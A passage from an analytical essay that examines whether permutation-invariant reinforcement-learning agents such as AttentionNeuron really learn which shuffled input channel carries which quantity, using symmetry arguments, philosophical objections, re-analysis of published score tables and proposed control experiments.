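A thermostat can contain a strip of two metals that bends as the room warms and switches off the heater at a set temperature. The strip's curvature carries information about the room's temperature. Bending the strip back by hand switches the heater on in a warm room, which shows that the thermostat uses this information. The strip can also be wrong, as when sunlight warms the casing and the heater stays off in a cold room. The thermostat therefore meets all three of Harding's criteria for representing temperature.

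It fails the fourth. The curvature follows the temperature only because the surrounding air warms the strip, and nothing in the device predicts how warm the room will be after ten more minutes of heating.

Some researchers would say that the thermostat doesn't perceive temperature. In *Grounding Perception*, Laflaquière, Hemion and colleagues (2018) say that an agent merely reacts to its environment when its inputs directly determine its actions, and perceives it only when it chooses actions based on their predicted outcomes. They list robots controlled by artificially evolved neural networks among the systems that react. Tang and Ha's cart-pole agent is also an evolved network, so by this standard a high score would not show that it perceives anything. Harding's criteria are easier to meet because they don't require predictions.

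The cart-pole agent receives the cosine and sine of the pole's angle as inputs, so information about the angle is easy to find inside the agent. A channel's role is never among the inputs, so it needs separate treatment. In the AttentionNeuron agent, the natural place to look for it is the gain, or multiplier, on each channel's reading.

The gains meet the information criterion if, over many shuffled episodes, they differ systematically between roles. Changing a gain changes the action by simple arithmetic, so showing that it does would prove little about use. A better test would replace each channel's gain with the average over all roles at the same moment in the episode, which removes the role information but keeps the overall scale. If the agent's score did not fall, the agent would not need that information. As for error, just after a reshuffle the gain on a channel reflects readings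 of the quantity that channel carried before. The agent's score falls under frequent reshuffling, possibly because it mistakes one role for another, but general disruption would explain the fall equally well.

Because Pedersen and Risi's network has no memory, what it computes for a single channel can carry no more information about that channel's role than the current reading does. The network still balances the pole almost perfectly.

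### What symmetry puts out of reach

Even a perfect learner cannot always work out which channel is which. A symmetry of the dynamics is a reordering P of the channels, with a matching reordering R of the actions, that leaves the transition rule unchanged:

T(Px, Ra) = P T(x, a) for every x and a

The simplest example has two identical point masses on a line, each with its own action:

x₁′ = x₁ + a₁,  x₂′ = x₂ + a₂

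Swapping the two positions with each other, and likewise the two actions, turns (x₁ + a₁, x₂ + a₂) into (x₂ + a₂, x₁ + a₁), which is the correct next state with its entries swapped, so the swap is a symmetry.

Now suppose the agent's observations and actions may both be shuffled. In one case, mass 1 starts at 3, mass 2 starts at 5, and both lists are in the usual order. The agent receives (3, 5), responds with the action (1, 0) and receives (4, 5). In the other case, mass 1 starts at 5, mass 2 starts at 3, and both lists are swapped. The agent again receives (3, 5) and responds with (1, 0), but the 1 is applied to mass 2, which moves from 3 to 4. The agent receives (4, 5) as before.

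The two cases also match at every later step, because the same history gives the agent the same internal state and the same choice of action, which leads to the same next observation. If both cases are equally likely and the reward treats the masses alike, no agent's internal state can carry information about which mass is which. A probe trained to identify the mass on a channel would be right half the time, however good the agent was.

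The agent can still learn part of how its observations and actions are ordered. Each can come in two orders, which makes four possible arrangements, or 2 bits of uncertainty if all four are equally likely. A single push removes 1 bit by revealing which channel responds to which action, but the agent cannot learn the other bit.

A fixed action order, which Tang and Ha's agents have, removes the ambiguity. If the first action always drives mass 1, the channel that responds to it must carry mass 1. An asymmetric reward can also remove it. If the reward is −|x₁| and an agent observes (3, 5) and receives −3, the first channel must carry mass 1. The agent can use this only if it receives the reward as an input, as Kirsch and colleagues' agent does and Tang and Ha's do not. A physical difference between the masses would also work, such as the second moving only half as far for the same push.

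When the reward is also symmetric, the ambiguity does not reduce the agent's reward, because the same response is best in both cases. "Mass 1" is then only the experimenter's label, and an agent that fails to recover it is not missing any knowledge of the dynamics.

Cart-pole has no such symmetry, because any reordering of its five channels changes the transition rule. An agent with enough experience could therefore, in principle, identify every channel's role. Cart-pole does have a mirror symmetry, which changes signs rather than the order of the channels. Reversing the signs of the position, both velocities, the sine and the push turns one possible motion into another, so an agent that didn't know the signs of its sensors and motor could not tell left from right.

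Robotics researchers have used symmetry to define what it means for an agent to start with no knowledge of its body. *A group-theoretic approach to formalizing bootstrapping problems* (2011) replaces the vague requirement of "no prior information" with the precise requirement that the agent's behaviour be invariant to certain groups of changes to its observations and commands, including permutations. Censi and Murray (2011), in *Bootstrapping, uncertain semantics, and invariance*, add that the changes an agent tolerates indirectly encode the assumptions it needs. By this measure, Tang and Ha's agents assume nothing about the order of their sensors but assume a fixed order of motors.

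### Robots with unlabelled sensors

Pierce and Kuipers worked with a simulated robot that moved around a room on two treads. It had 29 sensors: 24 distance sensors in a ring (one of them broken), a battery gauge, and four compass elements. The learning program received 29 numbers and could send two, and it started with no other information. It moved the robot around for five minutes, picking a new random command every second, and collected 3,000 observations.

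The program first compared the behavior of each pair of sensors in two ways. It calculated the average gap between their readings, d₁(i, j) = average over time of |x_i − x_j|, and it compared how often each sensor's readings fell in each range of values. It treated two sensors as similar if they were close by both measures, and it grouped sensors linked by a chain of similar pairs. The 23 working distance sensors formed one group, even though sensors on opposite sides of the ring behaved quite differently, and each of the other six channels formed a group of its own.

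Next, the program looked for positions in space whose distances matched d₁. Two dimensions were enough, and the positions formed a ring with a gap where the broken sensor should have been. The same method recovered the square layout of a simulated 5 × 5 camera. The program then tried 32 motor commands over 20 minutes and calculated the average motion each produced across the ring. The two main patterns of motion were turning on the spot, with the treads moving in opposite directions, and driving forward, with the treads moving together.

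This recovers the layout only up to rotation and reflection, because rotating or reflecting a set of points leaves the distances between them unchanged. The program cannot determine whether its ring runs clockwise or anticlockwise. A reflected ring would predict the effects of motor commands equally well, since the learned motions would be reflected too. The broken sensor is at the front left, so it would settle the direction if the program were told which side that sensor was on. The program also never learns that the sensors in its largest group measure distance. That description comes from the experimenters.

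The method depends on assumptions that don't hold for cart-pole. It assumes that neighbouring sensors give similar readings, but the five cart-pole channels measure different things. It also assumes a world without inertia, in which nothing changes unless the robot acts, but a tilted pole falls by itself. In *Learning from Uninterpreted Experience in the SSH*, Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues later described the 1997 result as solving "a very restricted version" of the problem.

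### Discovering a visual field by acting

When Pierce and Kuipers' program recovers the sensor layout, actions serve only to keep the robot moving. By contrast, sensorimotor contingency theory, which Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë proposed in 2001, holds that perceiving means mastering the regularities in how one's actions change one's sensory input. The theory offers a simple explanation of sensory substitution, in which a camera image pressed onto the skin can work like sight. The image changes with the camera's movements in the same way that visual input changes with eye movements.

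*Grounding the Experience of a Visual Field through Sensorimotor Contingencies* (Laflaquière, 2018) applies the theory to the visual field. The same edge produces very different signals at the centre and at the periphery of a retina, and their statistics need not be similar. A learner therefore has no general way to discover from watching alone that both signals come from the same edge, but if it moves its eye, it finds that one regularly turns into the other.

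*Autonomous Grounding of Visual Field Experience through Sensorimotor Prediction* (Laflaquière, 2016) tested the idea in an earlier simulation. It divided an 84 × 84 pixel camera into 49 patches, with lower resolution towards the edge. Each pixel had a fixed, random brightness scale, and the pixels within each patch were in a fixed, random order. The random scales would probably stop Pierce and Kuipers' first measure from working, since neighbouring pixels no longer give similar readings.

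The agent had eight possible eye movements, each of which shifted the scene by one patch width. It made 100,000 random movements in each of ten scenes and used mutual information to estimate how well the signal in one patch before a movement predicted the signal in another patch afterwards. For each movement, the mutual information was highest when the movement had shifted part of the scene from the first patch to the second. Weaker links between other patches came from regularities in the scenes, and they disappeared when the agent explored random noise.

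The agent then had to bring a chosen pattern to the centre of its view. It succeeded in all 1,000 trials, though the pattern always started in one of the eight patches around the centre, so one movement was enough. The agent had learned which signals in different patches correspond to the same piece of the scene, and which movement turns one into another. Some uncertainty remained where a blurred signal matched more than one sharp pattern. In one example, the two candidates had probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48.

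If the scenes have no preferred direction, symmetry also leaves eight possible interpretations of "up" and "right". Rotating the grid of patches by a quarter turn, or reflecting it, changes none of the links as long as the eight movements are relabelled to match. The agent in this experiment faced the mildest of the shuffling problems, because it was given the division into patches and its inputs never changed order after learning began.

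Two related simulations use the order of events to find structure that a single observation cannot reveal. In one, Laflaquière and colleagues gave an agent a motor and a sensor that measured the distance to a wall, which sometimes moved. By grouping states that frequently led to one another, the agent correctly separated its experience into 15 groups, one for each position of the wall. This worked only if the wall moved less often than the agent did. Similarly, an agent that must identify its channels after each reshuffle presumably needs enough time to act and observe the results before the next one.

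*Identification of Invariant Sensorimotor Structures as a Prerequisite for the Discovery of Objects* (Le Hir, Sigaud and Laflaquière, 2018) tested a method on two movable objects in a grid of random pixels. The objects' pixels were equally random, so they looked no different from the background in any single view. They differed only in keeping their internal pattern when they moved or when the background changed. After 30 million steps, the method found three groups of linked views, the number expected for two objects and a background.

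### Newman's and Putnam's objections

All these methods recover structure, meaning a pattern of relations among signals. Two arguments from philosophy suggest that we can infer very little from structure about what the signals stand for.

In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's view that perception reveals only the structure of the physical world, not the nature of the things in it. Newman replied that any collection of things has any given structure, provided there are enough of them. For example, to give three objects the structure "A leads to B, B leads to C, C leads to A", we can label them A, B and C in any order and define "leads to" as the relation that holds between exactly those pairs. We therefore learn nothing about the objects, except how many there are, from the claim that some relation with this structure exists. Russell conceded the point in a letter,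 adding that he had always assumed perceptions and physical events to be connected in space and time.

Hilary Putnam's permutation argument starts with an interpretation of a language that assigns an object to every name and a set of objects to every predicate. Suppose we shuffle all the objects in the world and reinterpret every word to match, so that "cat", for example, applies to whatever the shuffle puts in place of cats. Each sentence is true under the new interpretation exactly when it was true under the old one, so the truth of whole sentences cannot fix what the individual words refer to. This is a problem for interpretationism, which Williams (2005), in *The Inscrutability of Reference*, describes as the view that the best semantic theory fixes the facts about meaning.

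Both arguments seem to apply to an agent's internal states. If a network's states form a pattern that matches the motion of the pole, the same pattern will also match countless artificial relations among other objects. The match would then not be evidence that the states stand for the pole's motion.

The usual reply is that we cannot freely choose the relations. Suppose that an environment moves from state 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1 each time the agent presses a button, and that the agent's internal state moves from A to B to C and back to A. If "leads to" must mean "comes next when the agent presses the button", only three of the six ways to pair the letters with the numbers preserve the order. If the environment also gives a reward in state 1 and the agent is always in B when the reward arrives, only one pairing remains, with A matched to 3, B to 1 and C to 2.

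Time order, actions and causal links thus rule out almost all of Newman's and Putnam's alternatives. The only reorderings of the channels that remain are the symmetries of the dynamics, except those that the reward or a fixed action order excludes. This leaves two interpretations for the point masses when observations and actions are both shuffled, and one for cart-pole.

Yetman describes an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick that shows how a few known pairings can fix what the rest of a structure stands for. They gave a language model 60 examples of numerical colour codes paired with colour names, all from one part of the spectrum, and tested it on the rest. The correct name was among the model's top three answers 34% of the time. When they rotated the whole colour space, so that each code had a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same, the figure was 36%. When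 they paired codes and names at random, it was 13%. The model could evidently use the relations between colours under an unfamiliar labelling, but it needed the examples to determine which labelling applied.

Putnam answered appeals to causation by arguing that the statement "words refer to what causes our use of them" is just more theory, so the shuffle can reinterpret the word "causes" along with the rest. David Lewis replied in 1984 that the constraint is causation itself, not a sentence about causation that has to come out true. Whether or not this settles the question for human language, Lewis's reply suits artificial agents well, because an experimenter can move the pole, leave the cart alone and see which internal values change. The result doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the agent's internal states, although the test does assume that the experimenter's own words "pole" and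 "cart" refer to the pole and the cart.

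## What a steady score under shuffling shows

Tang and Ha write that because the order of the inputs is arbitrary, each channel's network has to "interpret and identify" the signal it receives. Ha and Tang add that it does so "by paying attention to the inputs received by the other sensory neurons". The published equations don't bear out this addition, since a channel's key depends only on that channel's own readings and the agent's past actions. Neither text spells out the reasoning from scores to knowledge, but it would go roughly like this:

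- The agent scores as well with its channels shuffled as with them in the usual order.
- No position in the agent's input has a fixed role.
- An agent can score well only if it knows the role of each channel.
- So the agent knows the role of each channel.

The conclusion follows from the premises. But the premises about shuffling and positions establish only that the agent doesn't succeed the way an ordinary network does, by having a suitable weight at the position where each quantity always arrives. The conclusion that the agent has knowledge depends on the claim that a good score requires knowledge.

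### Scores that the architecture guarantees

Tang and Ha tested their cart-pole agent and two ordinary networks under four conditions. The figures are averages and standard deviations over 1000 episodes.

| | 5 channels in order | 5 channels shuffled | Each channel twice | 5 channels and 5 of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network trained on 5 inputs | 593 ± 433 | 38 ± 120 | – | – |
| Ordinary network trained on 10 inputs | – | – | 593 ± 433 | 137 ± 242 |
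| AttentionNeuron agent trained on 5 inputs | 472 ± 426 | 471 ± 426 | 471 ± 425 | 461 ± 410 |

The invariance proof guarantees that the two scores, 472 and 471, will agree, so the test could have revealed little except a programming error. The one-point difference is well within chance, since an average over 1000 episodes with a standard deviation of 426 typically strays from the true average by about 426/√1000, or 13.5 (its standard error). If both tests used the same starting states, rounding is a likelier cause, because adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the last digit, and a falling pole magnifies small differences.

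The result with duplicated channels is also guaranteed, though less obviously, and did not require the agent to recognise the copies. Two copies of a channel receive the same readings, so they build up the same memory and have the same gain. Duplicating all five channels therefore exactly doubles their total contribution, and halving the layer's output cancels the difference. For example, readings of 2, 5 and 8, multiplied by gains of 1, 3 and 0, add up to 17. With every reading present twice, the sum is 34, which halves to 17.

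An untrained layer would also pass two of Tang and Ha's visual checks. One shows that the cart-pole agent's latent code looks identical in a shuffled and an unshuffled episode, and the other shows that the CarRacing agent attends to the same parts of the scene before and after shuffling.

Invariance also doesn't make an agent play well. Muzaffar and colleagues tested the original AttentionNeuron design partway through training. After a tenth of its training in Pong, its average score was −21, the worst possible. It scored 327 after 5,000 iterations on Ant and 383 after 800 on CarRacing. These partly trained agents are exactly as invariant to a fixed shuffle as the fully trained ones. Tang and Ha's three Ant agents are also invariant but differ in skill. The evolved one scored 2576 ± 75, the cloned one with the same architecture scored 2034 ± 948, and the larger cloned one scored 2579 ± 457.

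For an agent of this kind, then, the score with shuffled inputs adds no evidence beyond the unshuffled score. Any evidence that the agent has learned the channels' roles comes from how high the score is, with or without shuffling.

### What an ordinary network's failure leaves open

The ordinary network's score fell from 593 to 38 when its inputs were shuffled, which shows only that the network depends on input order. In Ant, an ordinary network's score fell from 2700 to 232 for the same reason.

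An ordinary network with shuffled inputs applies weights suited to the wrong roles, which is worse than not knowing the roles. An agent that treated all channels alike would not make this mistake, so 38 should not be treated as the score of an agent that doesn't know the roles. Pedersen and Risi's memoryless network, which has no way to work out roles over time, still balanced a pole almost perfectly, so a good score on that task doesn't require knowing every role.

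Swing-up is harder, since an order-independent agent without memory has to push the same way in some states that call for opposite pushes. An agent that scores 472 therefore probably treats some channels differently from others. This doesn't require identifying each channel's role, because the agent's action depends on the gain it applies to each reading, and channels that call for the same gain can be treated alike. Tang and Ha report no swing-up score for an agent that ignores roles, so it is unclear how much of the 472 depends on distinguishing channels.

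### What reshuffling adds

Reshuffling within an episode is more informative, because the invariance proof no longer covers agents with a memory for each channel. Tang and Ha reshuffled the inputs at five intervals. Each cell below gives the average and standard deviation, followed by the standard error in brackets, calculated from 1000 episodes for cart-pole and 100 for the other tasks.

| Steps between reshuffles | Cart-pole | Ant | Pong | CarRacing |
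|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 107 ± 146 (4.6) | 2053 ± 225 (22.5) | −20 ± 1 (0.1) | 732 ± 161 (16.1) |
| 50 | 163 ± 198 (6.3) | 2319 ± 188 (18.8) | −20 ± 2 (0.2) | 772 ± 163 (16.3) |
| 100 | 242 ± 254 (8.0) | 2406 ± 178 (17.8) | −10 ± 12 (1.2) | 768 ± 167 (16.7) |
| 200 | 318 ± 310 (9.8) | 2493 ± 105 (10.5) | −2 ± 17 (1.7) | 774 ± 182 (18.2) |
| 500 | 407 ± 380 (12.0) | 2548 ± 87 (8.7) | 18 ± 9 (0.9) | 805 ± 158 (15.8) |
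| No reshuffle | 472 ± 426 (13.5) | 2576 ± 75 (7.5) | 21 ± 0 (0) | 801 ± 147 (14.7) |

The standard errors are small enough to leave no doubt about the falls in cart-pole, Ant and Pong. In CarRacing, only the fall at 25 steps is clear. The scores at 50, 100 and 200 steps are each about 30 points below the score without reshuffling, a difference that could be due to chance.

The large standard deviations in cart-pole suggest that many episodes either succeed or fail outright. An agent that scored 857 in 55% of episodes and zero in the rest would have the average and standard deviation in the bottom row. So few episodes may score close to the average.

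The fall in the agent's cart-pole score from 472 to 107 when its inputs are reshuffled is better evidence that it distinguishes channels than its steady score under a fixed shuffle. If its actions depended only on the current collection of readings and its own last action, reshuffling would have no effect. The agent must therefore be using the separate memory it has built up for each channel, and it does badly when that memory is combined with readings from a different channel.

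This fits the idea that each memory encodes its input's role, and that the encoded role is wrong for a while after each reshuffle. It also fits a simpler explanation, that each memory only tracks how its reading has been changing. If a channel has been carrying the cart's position, 0.4, and a reshuffle replaces it with the pole's angular velocity, 2.0, a network that responds to recent change would register a jump of 1.6. It could then produce a violent push even if it had never encoded which quantity it was receiving. Tang and Ha's scores don't distinguish between the two explanations.

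With a reshuffle every 25 steps, Ant keeps 80% of its score, while cart-pole keeps 23%. Milder reshuffles don't explain the difference, because a random reordering leaves one channel in place on average, regardless of the number of channels. A typical reshuffle therefore moves 27 of Ant's 28 channels and four of cart-pole's five.

The difference is clearer when measured per reshuffle. A full episode of 1000 steps contains one reshuffle at an interval of 500 steps and 39 at an interval of 25. Dividing the lost points by the number of reshuffles gives a loss of 13 to 28 points each in Ant, which the agent normally earns in five to eleven steps. In cart-pole, the agent loses 65 points from one reshuffle halfway through, which it earns on average in about 138 steps.

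Several untested hypotheses could explain why Ant recovers so cheaply:

- The agent may identify its channels again within a few steps.
- Mistaking one channel for another may do little harm. The similarity of Ant's joint readings makes identification harder, but it also means that a memory built up for one joint may serve tolerably well for another.
- The agent may rely more on its past actions than on its readings. Walking is repetitive, and each channel's network receives all eight numbers of the previous action, which a reshuffle leaves alone.
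- A four-legged body may simply stay upright and keep moving through a few bad steps.

In cart-pole, by contrast, a few bad pushes can drop the pole, and the agent then has to swing it up again. The long recovery could reflect the physics of the task more than the time the agent needs to work out which input is which. The agent's score at each step after a reshuffle would help separate these two explanations, but the published figures are totals for whole episodes.

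### Does identification take time?

When the inputs are in order, Tang and Ha's agents score somewhat lower than ordinary networks. Tang and Ha attribute this to the time steps each channel's network needs to interpret its signal, but they did not test the explanation.

The reshuffling results allow a rough check. After a reshuffle, the agent has to identify its channels again, and its memories are now misleading, so one reshuffle should lower the score by about as much as the initial identification does, or more. In Ant, the gap between the ordinary network and the AttentionNeuron agent is 124 points, but a single reshuffle lowers the score by only 28. In cart-pole, the gap is 121 and a reshuffle lowers the score by 65, though the standard errors are too large for a firm conclusion.

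The comparison is inexact because an ant that is already walking may get through a few poorly controlled steps more easily than one starting from rest. Even so, identification time seems unlikely to explain the whole gap in Ant. The invariant network may also be less expressive, or its training may have ended at a worse solution.

Tang and Ha give the same explanation for CarRacing, where their agent scored 801 and the earlier AttentionAgent scored 901, but it fits this case poorly. Their agent's first layer can learn about a channel only from its stack of four frames, and the controller receives a latent code that no longer contains the order of the channels.

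### Noise channels and new backgrounds

With five channels of random noise added, the cart-pole agent scored 461, which is not distinguishably lower than the 472 it scored without them. Permutation invariance doesn't guarantee this result, so it is evidence about what the agent learned. In Tang and Ha's online demonstration, the agent also copes with ten noise channels alongside the five real ones, and they conclude that it can attend to just the useful channels.

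The noise was weak, however, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose the agent applied a gain of 1 to every channel. Five independent noise channels would add a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √5, or about 0.22, to a sum whose real terms can be as large as 2.0. Ten would add about 0.32. The agent could therefore tolerate this noise without distinguishing it from the real inputs. Adeel and Bilal's plots show that the original layer paid substantial attention to noise early in training, which is at least compatible with this explanation.

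Tang and Ha also halved the layer's output in this test, which halved the agent's response to the real channels. The score stayed steady, which suggests that the agent doesn't need very precise gains. A good score is therefore weaker evidence that the agent has worked out exactly what each channel carries.

The ordinary network's score of 137 is not a fair comparison. Tang and Ha trained that network on ten inputs, with every real channel present twice, and it may have come to depend on both copies. If so, replacing one copy with noise removed part of the signal it used as well as adding a disturbance. The AttentionNeuron agent trained on one copy of each channel and still received all five alongside the noise.

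In CarRacing, Tang and Ha replaced the green background with four images the agents had not seen in training. They compared their agent with AttentionAgent, which has the same controller, and with NetRand, which uses network randomisation to help agents generalise.

| | Training background | KOF | Mt. Fuji | Ukiyo-e | DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionAgent | 901 ± 54 | −81 ± 4 | −57 ± 38 | −107 ± 50 | −56 ± 23 |
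| NetRand | 480 ± 144 | 20 ± 84 | 356 ± 159 | 533 ± 111 | −27 ± 34 |
| NetRand with AttentionAgent | 885 ± 64 | −51 ± 14 | 709 ± 94 | 656 ± 131 | 122 ± 134 |
| AttentionNeuron with AttentionAgent | 801 ± 147 | 646 ± 189 | 503 ± 152 | 661 ± 140 | 171 ± 146 |

The AttentionNeuron agent kept between 63% and 83% of its score on three backgrounds and 21% on the fourth, while AttentionAgent alone failed on all of them. Tang and Ha suspect that the new layer removes information irrelevant to driving. But NetRand combined with AttentionAgent, which is not order-independent, did better on Mt. Fuji and equally well on Ukiyo-e, so order-independence is not necessary for this kind of transfer.

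The benefit may come from the keys, which the layer computes from differences between frames, but this has not been tested. If a background image stays still while the road moves, the differences in its patches are zero, as they are for plain grass, so the image has little influence on where the agent attends. Whatever the cause, the test concerns which patches influence the agent and provides no evidence that the agent has learned where those patches belong on the screen.

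### Two Pong screens that the agent cannot tell apart

The Pong agent scored a perfect 21 in all 100 test games without reshuffling. In Pong, a channel's role is the part of the screen its patch shows. Under certain assumptions about the images, one can prove that the agent's first layer often discards this information.

The proof depends on how the program shrinks the screen. The raw Pong screen has 210 rows and 160 columns, according to the Farama Foundation, which maintains a standard collection of Atari environments. Tang and Ha's agent receives grey frames of 84 by 84 pixels, but their paper doesn't specify how they resized them. Two widely used tools, OpenRL's *atari wrappers* and Stable-Baselines3's *Atari Wrappers*, shrink the frame to 84 by 84, and the OpenRL code does this by averaging over areas. The following calculation assumes that Tang and Ha also shrank the whole screen by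 averaging over areas. Anyone relying on the calculation should check this assumption against their released code.

Each pixel then covers 210/84 = 2.5 raw rows, and a patch six pixels tall covers 15. Suppose the ball is four rows tall and occupies raw rows 100 to 103, counting from 0. It fills pixel row 40, which covers 100 to 102.5, and 60% of pixel row 41, which covers 102.5 to 105. These are the last two rows of the patch that spans pixel rows 36 to 41.

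If the ball moves up by 15 raw rows, to rows 85 to 88, it fills pixel row 34 and 60% of row 35, the last two rows of the patch directly above. This exactly swaps the contents of the two patches, so that the upper one shows the ball and the lower one shows plain background, and it changes nothing else on the screen.

The same holds for the whole stack of four frames if the ball's path is 15 rows higher in all of them. If B is the patch with the ball and E is the plain patch, one screen gives the agent (…, E, B, …) and the other gives (…, B, E, …). The second list is a shuffle of the first, so a permutation-invariant layer without memory returns the same latent code for both if the previous action is also the same. Everything after the layer then receives identical input, so the agent must choose the same action.

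The argument requires the ball to move between areas of plain background. If it shares a patch with a wall, a paddle or a digit of the score, moving it changes the collection of patches. Between plain areas, the ball can move two or more patches, so it may be above the agent's paddle on one screen and below it on the other, and the agent still has to respond to both in the same way.

Tang and Ha say the layer learns to build a two-dimensional grid from the unordered patches. Under these assumptions, that grid can't be a complete map of the screen, because no later layer can recover the ball's height once the latent code has lost it.

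Horizontally, by contrast, a pixel covers 160/84, or about 1.9, raw columns, so the edges of the ball blur differently from one column to the next. The same blur recurs at the same place in a patch only after 80 raw columns, which is half the screen. In principle, the exact grey levels could therefore narrow the ball's column to two candidates half a screen apart. If Tang and Ha had first cropped the screen to 160 rows, the same would apply to the ball's height, and the proof for a shift of one patch would fail.

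### What the Pong agent may be using

If the assumptions hold, the perfect score shows that an agent can score well without identifying every channel's role. The agent wins even though most of the 196 patches are plain background and it can't determine where any of those come from.

Besides the ball's motion and its place within its patch, the agent can use the patches that contain the paddles. If a patch includes the ball and a nearby wall or paddle, it shows their relative positions. The score's digits show how far the game has progressed. None of these clues generally determines the ball's height, but a particular combination may occur at only one point in the games the agent actually plays.

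This suggests that the agent may have learned the right responses along a limited number of familiar games, a hypothesis Tang and Ha do not test. Older Farama Foundation documentation warns that Atari games are entirely deterministic, so an agent could do extremely well by memorising a sequence of actions and ignoring the screen. Some versions of the games prevent this by repeating the previous action with a probability of 25%, while others never repeat it. A common precaution, found in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.atari_preprocessing*, is to begin each game with a random number of steps without any action, up to 30 by default.

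Tang and Ha don't specify which version of Pong they used. If it had no random repeats and about 30 possible starts, an agent that always chose its highest-scoring action could play only about 30 different games, and many of the 100 test games would be repeats. The agent has no clock or long-term memory, so it could not replay a memorized sequence of moves, but it could still learn which move follows each collection of patches. Two screens with the same patches but different correct moves would not lower the score unless both came up.

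The standard deviation of 0 fits this hypothesis, but it would also fit an agent that is much better than its opponent. Muzaffar and colleagues obtained 21 ± 0 with their modified layer when they tested whether it could help the agent reconstruct spatial structure. The score alone isn't enough to tell, because the original layer reaches it too, apparently without the ball's full position.

Hiding part of the screen gives some evidence against the most extreme form of memorisation. Tang and Ha trained several agents with a percentage of patches hidden and tested them with different percentages, keeping the hidden positions fixed for each game. Scores fell as they hid more of the screen, so the agents respond to what the patches contain.

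An agent trained with 70% of the 196 patches missing (leaving about 59) played about as well as the built-in opponent, and it won every game when it received all the patches. An agent trained with 80% missing rarely won, but it also improved with the full set. An agent can improve this way without information about where the extra patches belong, because each visible patch contributes separately to the weighted average in the latent code.

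Tracking the ball does not easily explain how the agent plays level with its opponent when 70% of the screen is hidden. The ball is out of view for much of its path, and an agent with a memory of four frames soon loses track of it. The agent may instead use the opponent's paddle, which tends to follow the ball, or fall back on the moves its teacher made most often in similar situations.

### Why reshuffling ruins the Pong agent's play

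The Pong agent loses almost every point when its inputs are reshuffled every 25 steps, even though its first layer has no recurrent memory that reshuffling could disrupt.

The collapse suggests that Tang and Ha shuffled each frame before adding it to the stack, although the paper is unclear about the order. If they had stacked the four frames first and then shuffled the finished patches, the layer would have received the same collection of patches at every step as without reshuffling, so its output would have been the same and the score would have stayed at 21.

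In that case, the first three stacks after each reshuffle contain frames in both the old and the new order. A single channel then holds pieces from different parts of the screen, and the differences between its frames look like movement even where nothing has moved. This affects 12% of the agent's decisions with a reshuffle every 25 steps and only 1.5% with one every 200 steps, yet the average score at 200 steps is still −2.

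A game usually lasts about 2500 steps, so an interval of 200 means about 12 reshuffles per game. For the average to drop by 23 points, the agent would have to lose about a point or more from a typical reshuffle. Many reshuffles must happen while the ball is moving away from the agent, which should give it time to return to a good position. A reshuffle therefore seems to harm the agent's play for longer than the three mixed stacks last.

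We would expect this if the agent had learned only a limited range of games. It learned by copying a teacher that played well, so its training data may contain few examples of recovery from a bad position. Three wrong moves could take it into situations it has not learned to handle, and the next reshuffle may come before it returns to a familiar one.

A more mundane possibility is that the mixing lasts longer than it appears to. Tang and Ha's table gives the interval in steps, but their online article refers to frames. Atari agents often hold each action for four frames. If the intervals were in raw frames and the stack contained one frame per decision, the agent would receive mixed stacks for 12 of every 25 frames, or nearly half the game.

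The CarRacing agent has the same kind of first layer, but it loses only 9% of its score at the same interval. Averaging its latent codes should soften a brief disturbance, and its controller has a memory. It also learned from rewards for driving well, whereas the Pong agent only learned to copy a teacher. A car can drift for a moment and stay on the road, but the Pong agent loses the point if its paddle is out of place when the ball arrives. Any of these differences could explain the gap, even if the CarRacing agent has learned no more than the Pong agent about where its patches come from.

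## Controls for other causes of robustness

An agent's score could stay steady under shuffling because the agent knows the channels' roles, or for other reasons. These causes may produce the same scores, but each should make the agent respond differently to some further change. The table pairs each possible cause with a control, a test whose result should depend on whether that cause is at work. "Design only" means that neither Tang and Ha nor Pedersen and Risi ran the test on their agents.

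| Possible cause | Prediction | Control | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent moves in a fixed rhythm | It performs well without real observations | Replace the observations with noise | Design only |
| The policy gives the same output whatever it receives | No shuffle changes anything | Measure how much the actions vary | Run on teams by Thakur and Singhal |
| The agent recognises channels by range or average | It confuses channels once these match | Rescale the channels to match | Design only |
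| The agent relies on order-free totals | Changes that preserve the total have no effect | Alter two channels but keep their sum | Design only, though reshuffling is a stricter version |
| The agent has memorised certain orders | It fails on new orders | Test on orders left out of training | Run by Kirsch and colleagues |
| The agent knows only familiar situations | Any disturbance hurts as much as a reshuffle | Force a few random actions | Design only |
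| The agent identifies channels through the dynamics | It confuses channels when their response to actions changes | Change the physics or delay one channel | Design only |

The last row is the exception, since identification through the dynamics is real knowledge and not a robustness artefact.

### Movement that needs no sensors

A shuffle cannot harm an agent that makes no use of its sensors. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, built controllers of this kind for simulated walking and swimming. They are "open-loop", meaning that no sensor reading affects them, and each joint follows a fixed rhythm:

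desired position of joint i at time t = a_i · sin(θ_i(t) + φ_i) + b_i

Here a_i sets the size of the movement, b_i its centre and φ_i its timing relative to the other joints. The phase θ_i advances at a different speed in each half of the cycle.

On five tasks, including a version of Ant, these open-loop controllers, which have only about a dozen adjustable numbers, performed about as well as PPO but worse than SAC, a stronger learning algorithm. When one sensor failed or became noisy, the learned policies' scores fell, while the open-loop controllers' scores did not. Random pushes did lower the open-loop scores, because a controller without sensors cannot correct for them.

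Tang and Ha's Ant agent is not purely open-loop, because frequent reshuffling lowers its score by a fifth and would not affect an open-loop controller. But the agent may still get much of its rhythm from its own past actions. Replacing its sensor readings with noise would show how much.

In this agent, the latent code is a weighted sum of the raw readings, so replacing them all with zeros makes the code zero and the action constant. The ant would then stop walking even if its rhythm came entirely from past actions. Replacing the readings with noise that has each channel's usual average and spread avoids this problem, although it also makes the actions erratic.

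A recording from another episode would be more like the agent's normal inputs. However, if a deterministic agent receives the whole recording from the first step, it repeats the recorded episode's actions exactly, because its memory depends only on its readings and past actions. Replaying a whole recording can therefore test whether the task requires feedback, but not whether the agent uses it.

### Robustness from ignoring an input

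Recent robot policies show that robustness can come from ignoring part of the input. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested three policies that act on camera images and a written instruction. Such policies score above 90% on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks whose test scenes closely resemble the training scenes.

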